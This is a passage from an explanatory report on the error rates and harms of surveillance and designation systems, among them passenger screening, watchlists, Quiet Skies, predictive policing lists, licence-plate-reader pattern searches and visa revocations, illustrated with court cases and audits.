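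The German figures for 2022 look much worse than the later ones. Left party MPs noted in another Bundestag paper that the software produced 441,608 hits that year and that staff forwarded 87,845, which would mean they discarded 80 per cent. But the 2022 count seems to be of single hits, while the later ones are of cases, and one passenger on one flight can set off several hits that belong to the same case. The apparent improvement may therefore be only a change in how the police count. If half of the 2022 hits were repeats, the software would have opened about 221,000 cases and the discard rate would have been 60 per cent, about the same as now.

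The German checkers seem to have enough time to check each alert. Their unit has 100 posts, and if everyone had worked only on alerts, they could have spent about 43 minutes on each case in 2025. The true average must be lower, since the unit also handled more than 7,000 search requests from other agencies that year, but it is probably well above the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's names. The checkers' task is also easier. They have to decide whether the passenger is the person in the police database, and a date of birth or passport number can often settle that.

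### Patterns are a small part of the count

Most of these alerts are matches with police databases, in which the software recognises somebody an official had already listed, so they are not threat designation. Only the patterns flag people whom nobody suspected before, and they produced 4,615 of the German cases in 2025, less than 2%.

On 13 October 2025, Germany was using 83 patterns to screen passengers. These patterns are rules that people write in advance, because the EU's highest court has ruled out self-learning systems for this purpose. The federal police had asked for 53 of the patterns, customs for 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office for three. The oldest had been running since December 2021, and the newest was five days old.

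The government does not say how many of the pattern cases staff forwarded after review, and the number can't be worked out from the totals. If staff forwarded every pattern case in 2025, they must have discarded 60.5 per cent of the database cases, and if they forwarded none, they discarded 58.6 per cent. The overall discard rate is therefore a good guide to database matching, but the error rate for the patterns could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

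Even if all 4,615 cases were mistakes, the patterns' false positive rate would be only 0.0026 per cent of passengers, about a third of the best rate the NSA reported for SKYNET. But as with SKYNET, most of the people flagged could still be innocent. Pattern cases fell by a third between 2024 and 2025, although the number of passengers rose by 15 per cent. The police may have written narrower patterns or dropped some that had produced nothing, but the published figures don't show why cases fell.

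### What a confirmed hit confirms

The Left party's MPs described the hits forwarded in 2022 as genuine positives. This is right in the narrow sense that a checker had concluded that the record and the database entry matched, but a match does not mean that the passenger was dangerous.

Three-quarters of what German staff forwarded in 2025 appears to have had little to do with suspicion of anyone. The government counts 76,204 notifications that came from searches for objects, including lost and stolen passports. Suppose that Adem, the phone repairer in the earlier example, reports his passport missing, then finds it and flies on it. The software would correctly flag the passport and the checker would correctly confirm the match, even though Adem had only forgotten to tell the police that he had found it.

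Border officers found and identified the wanted person in 12,819 cases that year. The alert was for an open search or check in 5,408 of these cases, for finding out the person's whereabouts in 2,848, for discreet observation in 2,549, and for refusing entry in 458. The remaining 1,556 cases involved an arrest warrant. They made up 1.5 per cent of the cases that staff forwarded, or about nine for every million passengers. The government has no finer breakdown, so nobody outside the police can tell how many of those warrants were for terrorism and how many were for crimes such as fraud.

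If the two counts use the same unit, subtracting the notifications about objects leaves about 24,200 about people, and officers acted on roughly half of these. Some of the rest concerned people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. Measuring the errors that remain after review would require the number of passengers whom officers stopped and found to be somebody else, which has not been published.

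A correct match can also mislead if the list itself is wrong. For example, a police force may ask for discreet observation of a man because an informant has lied about him. Passenger screening will then correctly identify him at every airport he uses, and each confirmed hit will add a journey to his file. The significance of a match therefore depends on how names get onto the list.

### The American watchlist

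The US government's main terrorist watchlist, now called the Terrorist Screening Dataset, lists people whom officials have nominated. An agency nominates someone because it believes it has grounds to suspect that particular person. Software helps find and match records, but it does not have to choose the names.

CBS News (2023) reported that the list grew from about 120,000 people in 2003 to 1.16 million in 2017 and about 2 million at the end of 2023. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can see classified records, put the figure at about 1.1 million in a review published in January 2025. One person can have several records under different names, which might explain part of the gap. The two figures differ by nearly a million, which is a reason for caution about any error rate that uses the size of the list as its denominator.

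The standard for inclusion is "reasonable suspicion", which is lower than what American police need for an arrest. Russ Travers, an intelligence official who helped to create the watchlist, told CBS News that being on it "doesn't mean they're a terrorist", only that some agency wants a closer look. This makes precision hard even to define. An innocent person on the list is a false positive if the list is meant to contain terrorists, but may belong there if it is meant to contain anyone who was once under reasonable suspicion.

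Auditors have mostly examined whether the paperwork supports the listing. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent of 105 records that had already passed routine quality checks. A 2009 audit by the same office analysed 68,669 watchlist entries that originated with the FBI and found that about 35 per cent were attached to cases that no longer had, or had never had, a terrorism classification. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because a person listed under such a case may still be dangerous, and a record with a misspelt name may describe a real terrorist. The audits suggest that, at least in those years, officials were much better at adding names than at reviewing them.

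More recent evidence points to the same two problems. HSToday's *GAO*, a trade-press summary of answers from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, notes that officials may mistake a traveller for somebody on the list, or may keep a person on it when that is no longer warranted. Preventing mistaken matches requires a better way of telling namesakes apart, while removing people who no longer belong on the list requires somebody to reopen their cases.

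Travellers can ask the Department of Homeland Security for redress, and the department has said that about 98 per cent of those who apply have no connection to the watchlist. Officials tend to offer this figure as reassurance, but it covers only people who complained, many of them because of a random search, a visa problem or a namesake, so it gives almost no information about the people who are on the list. The 2007 audit is more informative about them. Officials reviewed the watchlist records behind redress complaints and found that 45 per cent were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. People who complain are not a random sample, and those with the weakest cases against them may be the most likely to complain. Even so, 45 per cent is a high rate for records that had been in daily use, and officials discovered it only because the travellers had objected.

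A new independent review now looks less likely. The oversight board had only one member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), which quotes a critic's objection that the board no longer had the multiple members or the independence it was supposed to have.

### Quiet Skies

On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger who was not on the watchlist tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, responded by writing rules to find travellers whom no agency had nominated for the watchlist.

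According to the GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), analysts turned current intelligence into rules, such as an age range combined with a flight from a certain country. A program called Silent Partner applied the rules to people flying to the United States, and everybody who matched got a pat-down and a test for traces of explosives. Quiet Skies, fully operational since 2012, used about 7 per cent of these rules to keep selecting people for searches on later flights. After a set period or number of flights, the TSA moved them to a cleared list.

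In March 2018 the TSA began assigning air marshals to watch Quiet Skies passengers on as many flights as it could. The marshals' checklist included whether a passenger went to the bathroom, touched their face or stared, according to the travel site The Points Guy. After each flight the marshals filed either "nothing to report" or an account of what they had seen.

Lawyers and privacy officials reviewed the rules every quarter. In one case, an official questioned a rule that treated a certain travel pattern as a sign of high risk, and the analysts revised it. The TSA's procedure also required written approval before a rule took effect, except in emergencies. Officials told the GAO that there had been about one emergency in three years, but that they had put about 90 per cent of rule changes into effect on verbal approval and written the memo afterwards.

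The TSA had much less evidence on whether the rules worked. In January 2019 it counted how many Quiet Skies passengers from the previous four and a half years had later been added to the terrorist watchlist. The GAO does not give the result, and TSA officials said they could not interpret it without knowing how many other passengers had been added in the same period. The count also left out 93 per cent of the rules. The analysts also did not regularly read the air marshals' reports, which were the only written record of what the flagged people did.

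The TSA already had a usable comparison group, because its screening system also picks passengers at random for the same enhanced search. If the search turned up weapons or other forbidden objects on 1.5 per cent of 10,000 people chosen by rule and 1 per cent of 10,000 chosen at random, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and the rules would have shown some value. If the rates were equal, the rules would be no better than random selection. The test would have cost little, though forbidden objects are an imperfect stand-in for terrorism, since most people who carry them have just forgotten to unpack them.

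Little is known about the results. The Boston Globe reported in August 2018 that marshals had followed about 5,000 people since March and judged none of them suspicious. According to The Points Guy, the Homeland Security inspector general found that the programme led to one passenger being refused travel between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The inspector general also concluded in a 2020 audit, summarised by HSToday, that the TSA had never set goals for judging the programme. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 kept passengers on the list after they should have been removed. In one case described by the GAO, an update left 808 people on the list, and they continued to be searched until staff noticed that the numbers looked wrong.

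Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem closed Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, she said it had not stopped a single terrorist attack and cost about $200 million a year. Most of that money presumably went on air marshals, because the intelligence office had spent only $1.2 million on the programme in roughly its first six years. Noem also accused the previous administration of using the programme against political opponents. The House Oversight Committee (2025) requested records because it suspected the same, while House Homeland Security Committee Democrats called the accusation a lie in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025).

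Stopping no attacks is only weak evidence against the rules used to flag passengers. Suppose that one passenger in a million is planning an attack, which is surely an overestimate, and that the rules make a flagged passenger 100 times as likely to be one. Only one flagged passenger in 10,000 would then be an attacker, and marshals who followed 5,000 people would probably meet none. Such low odds also made following them a poor use of marshals, since each of those 5,000 people could have a team of armed officers watching them on the flight.

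### Police lists in Chicago and Los Angeles

Police forces that score residents for violence have an advantage over agencies that look for terrorists, because shootings are common enough to count. Chicago's police drew up their first Strategic Subject List in 2013. It named 426 people whom a program rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, partly because the police had arrested them alongside people who were later killed. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene before any violence happened.

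Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, an American research institute, published an evaluation of this pilot in 2016. They could not assign people to the list at random, so they used records to build a comparison group of people who had seemed about as likely to be listed. They also checked whether citywide homicides departed from their earlier trend.

Neither test showed a reduction in violence. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the city's homicide trend did not change. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to look for suspects after a shooting, though it was meant to prevent shootings. Commanders had little guidance on how else to use it.

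The evaluation separates two things that are easy to run together, whether the prediction was any good and whether acting on it helped. On prediction, only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were on the list. Three deaths among 426 people is still about 47 times the rate for Chicago as a whole. So the program had found people in unusual danger, but had missed more than 99 per cent of the victims, and 423 of the 426 people on the list were not killed. (A list for gun violence should also get credit for those who were wounded or who shot someone else, so its overall precision was higher than this.)

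The department later replaced the short list with scores from 0 to 500 for nearly 400,000 people. The city's inspector general reviewed the scoring in January 2020, two months after the police had stopped using it, and criticised unreliable scores, poor training and loose control over who could see the results. The inspector general also objected that an arrest could raise a person's score even if it never led to a conviction, which meant that a mistaken arrest could raise it too.

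The Los Angeles police ran a programme called LASER, part of which ranked "chronic offenders" by points. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each recorded contact with the police in the past two years added one point.

The police department's inspector general audited LASER in March 2019. Of the people in the chronic-offender programme, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime, although the programme existed to target violent people with guns. Police divisions had applied the criteria differently, and the data were too poor to establish whether the programme had reduced crime. The department had suspended the ranking in summer 2018, and it ended LASER in April 2019.

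### The figures and their denominators

The percentages below measure different things, and only the rows about discarded alerts can be compared with one another.

| System and period | What the figure counts | Denominator | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU passenger screening, 2019 | Alerts that staff discarded | Passengers flagged by software | 81% |
| German screening, 2022 | Hits that staff discarded | 441,608 hits | 80% |
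| German screening, 2024 | Cases that staff discarded | 214,240 cases | 58% |
| German screening, 2025 | Cases that staff discarded | 247,042 cases | 59% |
| German screening, 2025 | Wanted people found on an arrest warrant | 100,406 forwarded cases | 1.5% |
| US watchlist, 2009 audit | Entries without a current terrorism case | 68,669 FBI entries | 35% |
| US traveller redress | Applicants with no link to the watchlist | People who applied | About 98% |
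| Chicago list, 2013–14 | Listed people who were killed | 426 people on the list | 0.7% |
| Chicago list, 2013–14 | Homicide victims who were on the list | 405 victims | 0.7% |
| LASER, 2019 audit | People with at most one arrest for violence | People in the programme | 44% |

The two Chicago rows have the same value only because the list happened to include about as many people as there were victims that year. One row measures precision and the other sensitivity, so the values would have differed if the list had been ten times as long.

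### People nobody flagged

Chicago is unusual in having a figure for sensitivity. The police learn of almost every homicide, whether or not the victim was on a list, so the missed cases can be counted. There is no such record of terrorists or smugglers who pass through an airport unnoticed. The German figures don't cover the passengers whom the software did not flag, and offenders are so rare that a spot check of a few thousand of them would probably find none.

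Auditors can sometimes find people missing from a watchlist by starting from another source. For a 2009 audit, the Justice Department checked whether a sample of people the FBI was already investigating for terrorism were on the watchlist. The FBI had failed to nominate 15 per cent of them. This method covers only suspects the agency already knows about, so the true share of terrorists missing from the list was presumably higher.

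### When a flag produces its own evidence

RAND's finding about arrests suggests that a flag can change the outcome that auditors later use to judge it. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 people on a list shoot someone, as do 20 of 1,000 similar people who are not on it. The police solve four of the shootings by unlisted people but ten of those by listed people, because they look through the list first after each shooting. Judged by arrests, listed people seem two and a half times as dangerous as the others, although both groups shot people at the same rate. If developers train the next version on those arrests, it will learn to look for more people like the ones on the list.

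LASER's point system contained a loop of this kind. When an officer stopped a man because of his high score, recording the stop added another point. A man stopped once a month would collect 24 points in two years, more than the 20 he could get for being an armed, violent gang member on parole. The TSA's test of Quiet Skies had a milder form of the problem, since a search or an air marshal's report could in principle supply the information that put a passenger on the watchlist.

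Intervening can also make a correct designation look wrong. If a visit from the police persuades a man not to avenge his cousin, an auditor who looks only at outcomes will count him as a false positive. An attacker who abandons his plan after an unexpected pat-down will look like an innocent traveller. A comparison group therefore matters more than a large sample. The RAND researchers compared people on Chicago's list with similar people whom the police had left alone, which let them look for a preventive effect, but they didn't find one.

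## Court records and individual cases of people wrongly flagged

Lawsuits sometimes reveal why a system flagged a particular person or what officers did next, details that official counts rarely show. Some of the most detailed recent evidence concerns American drivers whom police stopped because of where they had been.

### Three traffic stops

Police first used licence-plate readers to find cars they were already looking for, but some agencies now also search the records for journeys that seem suspicious. The table describes three stops that followed such a search. Grace Knowles described one of them to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which published her account in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026). Details of the other two come largely from court and police records that Associated Press reporters examined for *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining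 those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025).

| | Grace Knowles, September 2025 | Alek Schott, March 2022 | Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Plate-reader sightings in several states | Records of an overnight trip from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas | Plate-reader records of a drive towards the Mexican border |
| Inference | "Suspicious travel patterns" | Possible smuggling | Possible contraband |
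| Reason stated for the stop | Too long in the left lane | Drifting over the line at the edge of the road | Driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Search | None reported | Truck, for about 40 minutes, after he refused consent | Vehicle, with his consent |
| Result | Released | Nothing found; released after more than an hour | No contraband; arrested over cash, never charged |

Knowles was between jobs and on a road trip from Virginia. The officer, who said he worked for the FBI, suspected she was lying about having come from New Orleans because his software had no sightings of her car there. A driver can easily cross a city without passing a camera connected to one particular system. Knowles persuaded him with a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He then invited her into his car and showed her a map of where cameras had photographed her plate. Her account is the only evidence of the stop. It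 is unclear whose software the officer was using, but Stanley thinks it may have been part of the Border Patrol's programme.

### The Border Patrol's tips

The US Border Patrol began looking for suspicious journeys about a decade ago. It has its own license plate readers, some of them hidden in roadside safety barrels, and has also used cameras run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. For a time it could search at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states through Flock Safety, the leading American supplier. Software turns each photograph into a plate number with a place and time. The agency combines many sightings into what it calls a vehicle's "pattern of life", and an algorithm flags unusual patterns for a person to inspect.

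Drivers have attracted suspicion by taking back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. An agent who finds a journey suspicious may tip off local police, who then watch for a traffic offence as a reason to stop the driver. Officers call these stops "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the tip from the driver.

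Gutierrez Lugo drove for a small company that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico, so his ordinary work involved long trips to the border that could resemble smuggling. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the cash came from customers' payments. The tip would count as a success if measured by arrests, even though the search had disproved the suspicion of smuggling. Prosecutors later dropped their attempt to keep the money and the vehicle.

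Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a strict policy framework and within the law. It declines to describe specific uses, citing national security. A former official gave a better defence, comparing the system to the hunches agents have always formed about smugglers' cars and routes. Software could well be more consistent than a tired agent at the roadside. But it assesses millions of cars, far more than any agent sees, so it could cause far more mistaken stops even if it were wrong less often. Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats have questioned the programme's legality, as Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*.

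### Schott's lawsuit

Alek Schott sells specialised products to pipeline companies, and Carrizo Springs is near one of the world's largest oil fields. Many innocent people presumably make the same overnight trip from Houston for oil business, but a record of the journey does not show why they made it.

Joel Babb, the Bexar County sheriff's deputy who stopped Schott, put him in the passenger seat of the patrol car and asked about drugs, cash and his trip. According to *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, an account by the Institute for Justice, the non-profit law firm that represented Schott, Babb said he worked for a "criminal interdiction unit" and did not write tickets. When Schott refused a search, Babb called for a drug-detection dog. Body-camera video shows the handler gesturing upwards just before the dog jumped at the truck. The deputies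 treated the jump as an alert, searched the truck and found nothing.

Someone could have cleared Schott at each step. He answered the questions calmly, and his explanation was easy to check with a phone call to his customer. Babb instead cited nervousness and a lack of detail as grounds for suspicion. The dog should have been an independent test, but a handler who expects drugs can influence the dog.

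Video from Schott's own dashboard camera showed that he had not drifted out of his lane. Without it, the case would have been his word against a deputy's. The Bexar County Sheriff's Office's *Response to Grievance* (2025), filed as a court exhibit, upholds Babb's dismissal in June 2024 for switching off his patrol car's camera and writing an untruthful report about it. None of the listed reasons concerns the federal tip or the search. Babb said he had not known the camera was off and had only been doing his job.

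On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County, Texas, liable in a case over a surveillance-linked traffic stop. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), the jury held the county responsible for systematically violating thousands of people's Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches and seizures. Putman (2026) reported in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that the alleged lane violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom.

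The verdict was narrower than the title of the law firm's announcement, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (Institute for Justice, 2026). The jury decided that a county was liable. It had no power to end the Border Patrol's programme, and it did not rule that an unusual journey can never justify suspicion. The Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that police may stop a driver for a real traffic offence even if they have another motive. If Schott had been driving at 50 in a 45 zone, as Gutierrez Lugo reportedly was, the stop itself would have been much harder to challenge, though he could still have objected to the long detention and the search.

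The published evidence does not establish whether an algorithm flagged Schott's journey or an agent noticed it while looking through records. Babb testified that federal agents "actually watch travel patterns on the highway" through plate scans and other technology. He belonged to a WhatsApp group in which Border Patrol agents and deputies exchanged tips, and Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages after Babb had deleted the chat from his phone. The agents also knew that Schott had met a female colleague at his hotel, which they are unlikely to have learned from plate readers alone. People chose to send the tip, cited a lane violation that had not occurred, prolonged the stop and carried out the search.

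### What Flock sells to police

Flock offers pattern searches directly to police departments. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, quotes the company's descriptions of three. "Multi-State Insights" alerts police when cameras in several states have detected "suspect vehicles", "Convoy Search" finds vehicles that often appear together, and a third tool finds vehicles seen in several places. By 2026, according to Stanley's later article, some police were also using a newer Flock system to ask an AI open-ended questions about plate records, arrest records, case files and data bought from commercial brokers.

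In Reason's *Was it a coincidental traffic stop or AI powered surveillance* (2026), a Flock spokesperson said, "We do not engage in predictive policing." The company says its cameras send alerts about vehicles already linked to crimes or missing people, and that police use its records to investigate reported crimes.

Whether this answers the criticism depends on how police use each tool. If "suspect vehicles" are only those the police have already listed, Multi-State Insights tracks known suspects and does not designate new ones. A search of several crime scenes also starts from real crimes. Suppose burglars hit three warehouses in a city with 500,000 vehicles, and 4 per cent of the vehicles passed each warehouse during the relevant hours. If those trips were independent, about 32 innocent vehicles would have passed all three by chance. A detective could find that list useful, but being on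 it would be very poor grounds for stopping any one driver. Flock's reply does not cover searches for cars that merely travel together or cross state lines, which do not start from a crime.

Police can misuse the records without a pattern-matching program. Stanley writes that in April 2025 police targeted a driver for traveling back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan, because marijuana is legal in Michigan. The officers relied on their own theory about what such trips mean.

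Flock also says that its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025, according to *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 40 per cent of the customers it surveyed reported that Flock was involved in at least half of their recoveries of stolen vehicles. These are substantial benefits, but a stolen car is on a list because its owner reported it. The figures support using cameras to recognise known plates, but do not show whether an unusual route indicates crime.

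### Misread plates

*Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, analyses 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed plate readers contributed to police stopping or arresting innocent people. A later version of the institute's list has 36 entries. The readers caused about a third of the errors, for example by confusing a 7 with a 2. In the rest, officers had entered the wrong information, left a recovered car on a list of stolen ones or misinterpreted the data. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising their mistake.

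Flock says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. Yet in Roseville, California, the cameras misread the plate in 71 per cent of the 1,427 alerts they sent over two years. Both figures can be true because wanted cars are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million passing cars are wanted. The cameras send valid alerts for 93 of them, but they also misread about 70,000 plates. If one misreading in 300 matches a wanted car's plate, the cameras send another 233 alerts, so about 71 per cent of all the alerts are wrong.

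These mistakes are easier to discover than mistaken inferences. An officer can detect a misreading in seconds by comparing the plate on the car with the one in the alert. But the camera recorded Schott's journey correctly. He had gone to Carrizo Springs and back, so rereading the record would only have confirmed the suspicion.

In November 2025, police in San Diego were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, but they had no plate number. Flock's software found a car of the same make and colour, and officers arrested Hugo Parra, a passenger in it. Police also had a witness statement, but the man they wanted wore a grey hoodie and Parra's was white, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026). The camera had recorded the car five miles away at the time of the crime, which could have cleared Parra, but he spent nearly a month in jail.

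### Rahinah Ibrahim

On 2 January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, in front of her 14-year-old daughter. Ibrahim was using a wheelchair while recovering from surgery. The police held her for about two hours because her name was on the US government's no-fly list. She flew home the next day, and later that month the State Department revoked her visa. When she tried to return in March, she could not board her flight.

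In November 2004 an FBI agent put Ibrahim on the no-fly list by mistake. Agents were supposed to tick the lists a person should stay off on the nomination form, and he ticked the boxes the wrong way round. According to the trial judge, William Alsup, the agent learned of his error only when her lawyers questioned him in September 2013.

The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim posed no threat to national security. In January 2014 Alsup ordered officials to find and correct every record derived from the mistaken form. He compared a mistaken entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because agencies copy entries from one database to another.

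An agent, not an algorithm, put Ibrahim on the list by mistake, and software distributed the error and reproduced it accurately at the airport. Confirming that she was the woman on the list could not reveal the mistake. Someone had to ask the agent why he had put her there, and the government resisted disclosure throughout. In 2019 an appeals court ordered the trial judge to reconsider how much the government should pay her lawyers, who had asked for more than $3.6 million in fees. Few wrongly listed people could find lawyers willing to work that long without knowing whether they would be paid.

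### Latif v. Holder

Ayman Latif, a disabled veteran of the US Marine Corps, was living in Egypt when an airline refused to let him board a flight home in 2010. He and 12 others sued. They had all used the official complaints procedure, but the government's replies neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the no-fly list, and gave no reasons. People who don't know what the government suspects can't correct its mistakes. Adem, the phone repairer in the earlier example, would need to know what it suspected before he could explain that the phone belonged to his brother-in-law.

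In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown ruled that this procedure violated the constitutional right to due process, which includes notice of the government's reasons and a meaningful chance to answer them. That October the government told seven of the 13 plaintiffs that they were not on the list. This does not establish an error rate of 54 per cent, because the government did not say that it had ever listed the seven by mistake. The plaintiffs had also chosen to sue, so they may not be representative of everyone on the list, and officials may have removed some of them to make the case easier to defend.

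The government then changed its procedure. Americans on the no-fly list can now learn that they are on it and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons, which they can answer in writing. The summary can leave out secret evidence, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision.

Four plaintiffs who remained on the list continued the case, arguing that the new procedure was still unfair. Government lawyers had described the listings as predictive judgements about what people might do. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, replied that the government had not tested the accuracy of its officials' predictions, and that most were likely to be wrong because terrorists are so rare. Critics make the same base-rate argument against software. The appeals court upheld the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019),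 so an American can stay on the list without anyone having measured how often such predictions come true.

### Visas and deportations

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Officials called the effort "Catch and Revoke". Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had revoked perhaps more than 300 visas. He argued that a visa is a privilege and that the United States need not host people who take part in disruptive campus activism.

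According to the evidence in court, people played a larger part in the process than the announcement suggested. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, Peter Hatch, a senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified about how his office chose student protesters to investigate. The office started with more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. Analysts wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of these people and passed the reports on, and State Department officials decided on the visas. In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech.

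Rumeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, was one of the people in that case. She had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. The State Department revoked her visa in March 2025, and masked agents arrested her in the street four days later. According to the Washington Post, the department had written in a memo before the arrest that it had found no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. The reviewer seems to have noticed that the accusation was weak, but the arrest went ahead. She spent about six weeks in detention before a judge released her. There is no public proof that an AI system selected her or any other named student.

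Automation is better documented in a second group of student cases. In spring 2025 ICE compared the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI index of criminal records. An official testified that 10 to 20 employees worked on the project, which produced about 6,400 matches. ICE then ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. One of the students, Akshar Patel, had faced a reckless driving charge that a court dismissed. The match could be accurate in such a case, because the index can include people who were never convicted. The government began restoring the records in late April, after judges in many parts of the country ruled against it.

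ICE also uses Palantir's software to track and round up immigrants, according to The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026). In April 2025 the agency gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, partly to help it choose whom to arrest first. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, helps ICE decide where to look for people to deport. It maps possible targets, creates a file on each and scores how likely the person is to live at the address shown.

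An ICE officer described ELITE in an Oregon court case about arrests without warrants. He compared it to Google Maps and said that officers preferred areas with many possible targets. He also acknowledged that an address with a high score could be wrong. The score estimates where someone lives, not the chance that the person is deportable. In the same case, officers had scanned a detained woman's face with another app, which returned two different names, both wrong. Officers decided which area to search and whom to detain, but the map influenced which neighbourhoods they focused on, and this also drew their attention to residents who were not on it.

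### Kinds of harm

Death is the most serious harm and the hardest to bring before a court, because the victim cannot testify and the attacker usually holds the evidence. The accounts of bombed homes in Gaza come from soldiers and journalists, not from trials. None of the drivers described above died, but people can easily get hurt in a stop at gunpoint. In Toledo, Ohio, police acting on a misread license plate set a dog on an innocent driver.

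Detention ranges from Ibrahim's two hours to several weeks, and its length depends more on how serious the accusation is than on how good the evidence is. The Institute for Justice's list includes people who spent 12, 13 and 30 days in jail after police misused or misinterpreted plate-reader evidence. They were held much longer than people stopped because of their travel patterns, probably because police thought they had found a suspect in a particular violent crime.

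Searches and seizures can be expensive even when no one is held overnight. Schott wrote in an email filed as part of *Babb Emails* (Schott, 2025) that the county had paid $7,268.46 for damage to his truck. Gutierrez Lugo's employer estimated that he spent $20,000 on legal fees to clear his driver's name and recover the trailer. In Detroit, police misinterpreted plate data and kept an innocent woman's car for several weeks.

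Losing legal status or the ability to travel can do more lasting damage, because other rights depend on them. Ibrahim could no longer enter the country where she had studied and worked. Latif said the government had reduced his disability benefits because he could not fly back for a medical evaluation.

Self-censorship affects people whom no system has flagged. At the Boston trial, Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, testified that she had decided not to publish an article critical of the government. Nadje Al-Ali, a German professor at Brown University, had cancelled a research trip abroad. As far as anyone knows, neither was on a list of people to deport. A system can have this effect without being accurate, and an unpredictable one may frighten more people because nobody can be sure which remarks are safe.

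### From cases to rates

One proven case shows that a system has harmed an innocent person, but not how often it does so, because people who sue are not typical of those harmed. Schott, for example, had video, a job and a law firm that charged him nothing. He guesses that for every person like him, a thousand cannot pursue a case.

The number of lawsuits does not indicate how many innocent drivers a programme stops, because a programme that stops 20 and one that stops 20,000 could each be sued once. Successful stops are just as hard to count, because there may be no public record of how agents found a smuggler caught by the Border Patrol's programme. Babb testified that his police reports usually described a federal tip only as "prior knowledge", and former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing its cameras.

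Estimates of how often these searches find contraband vary widely. As Babb let Schott go, he said that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers interpret to mean that most of the unit's searches find nothing. A former Border Patrol agent in California claimed that the programme there found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Babb was probably trying to reassure an annoyed driver, and the agent was describing his own work and didn't say how many stops he had counted. Texas police searched 379,680 vehicles or people during stops in 2022 and found contraband less than half the time, according to the Institute for Justice. But those searches had many different causes, so the figure doesn't show how often stops that followed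 a tip found contraband.

At least one place, the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, regularly reported the outcome of every stop that followed a Flock license plate alert. In a typical reporting period, police released the drivers in a third or more of these stops because of problems with the data. The village ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

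## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in an earlier survey of nine countries, including the United States.

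Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they could see only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. They answered, saw the advice and could then change their answers. The researchers counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, because participants could still see enough in those rounds to work out the right answer.

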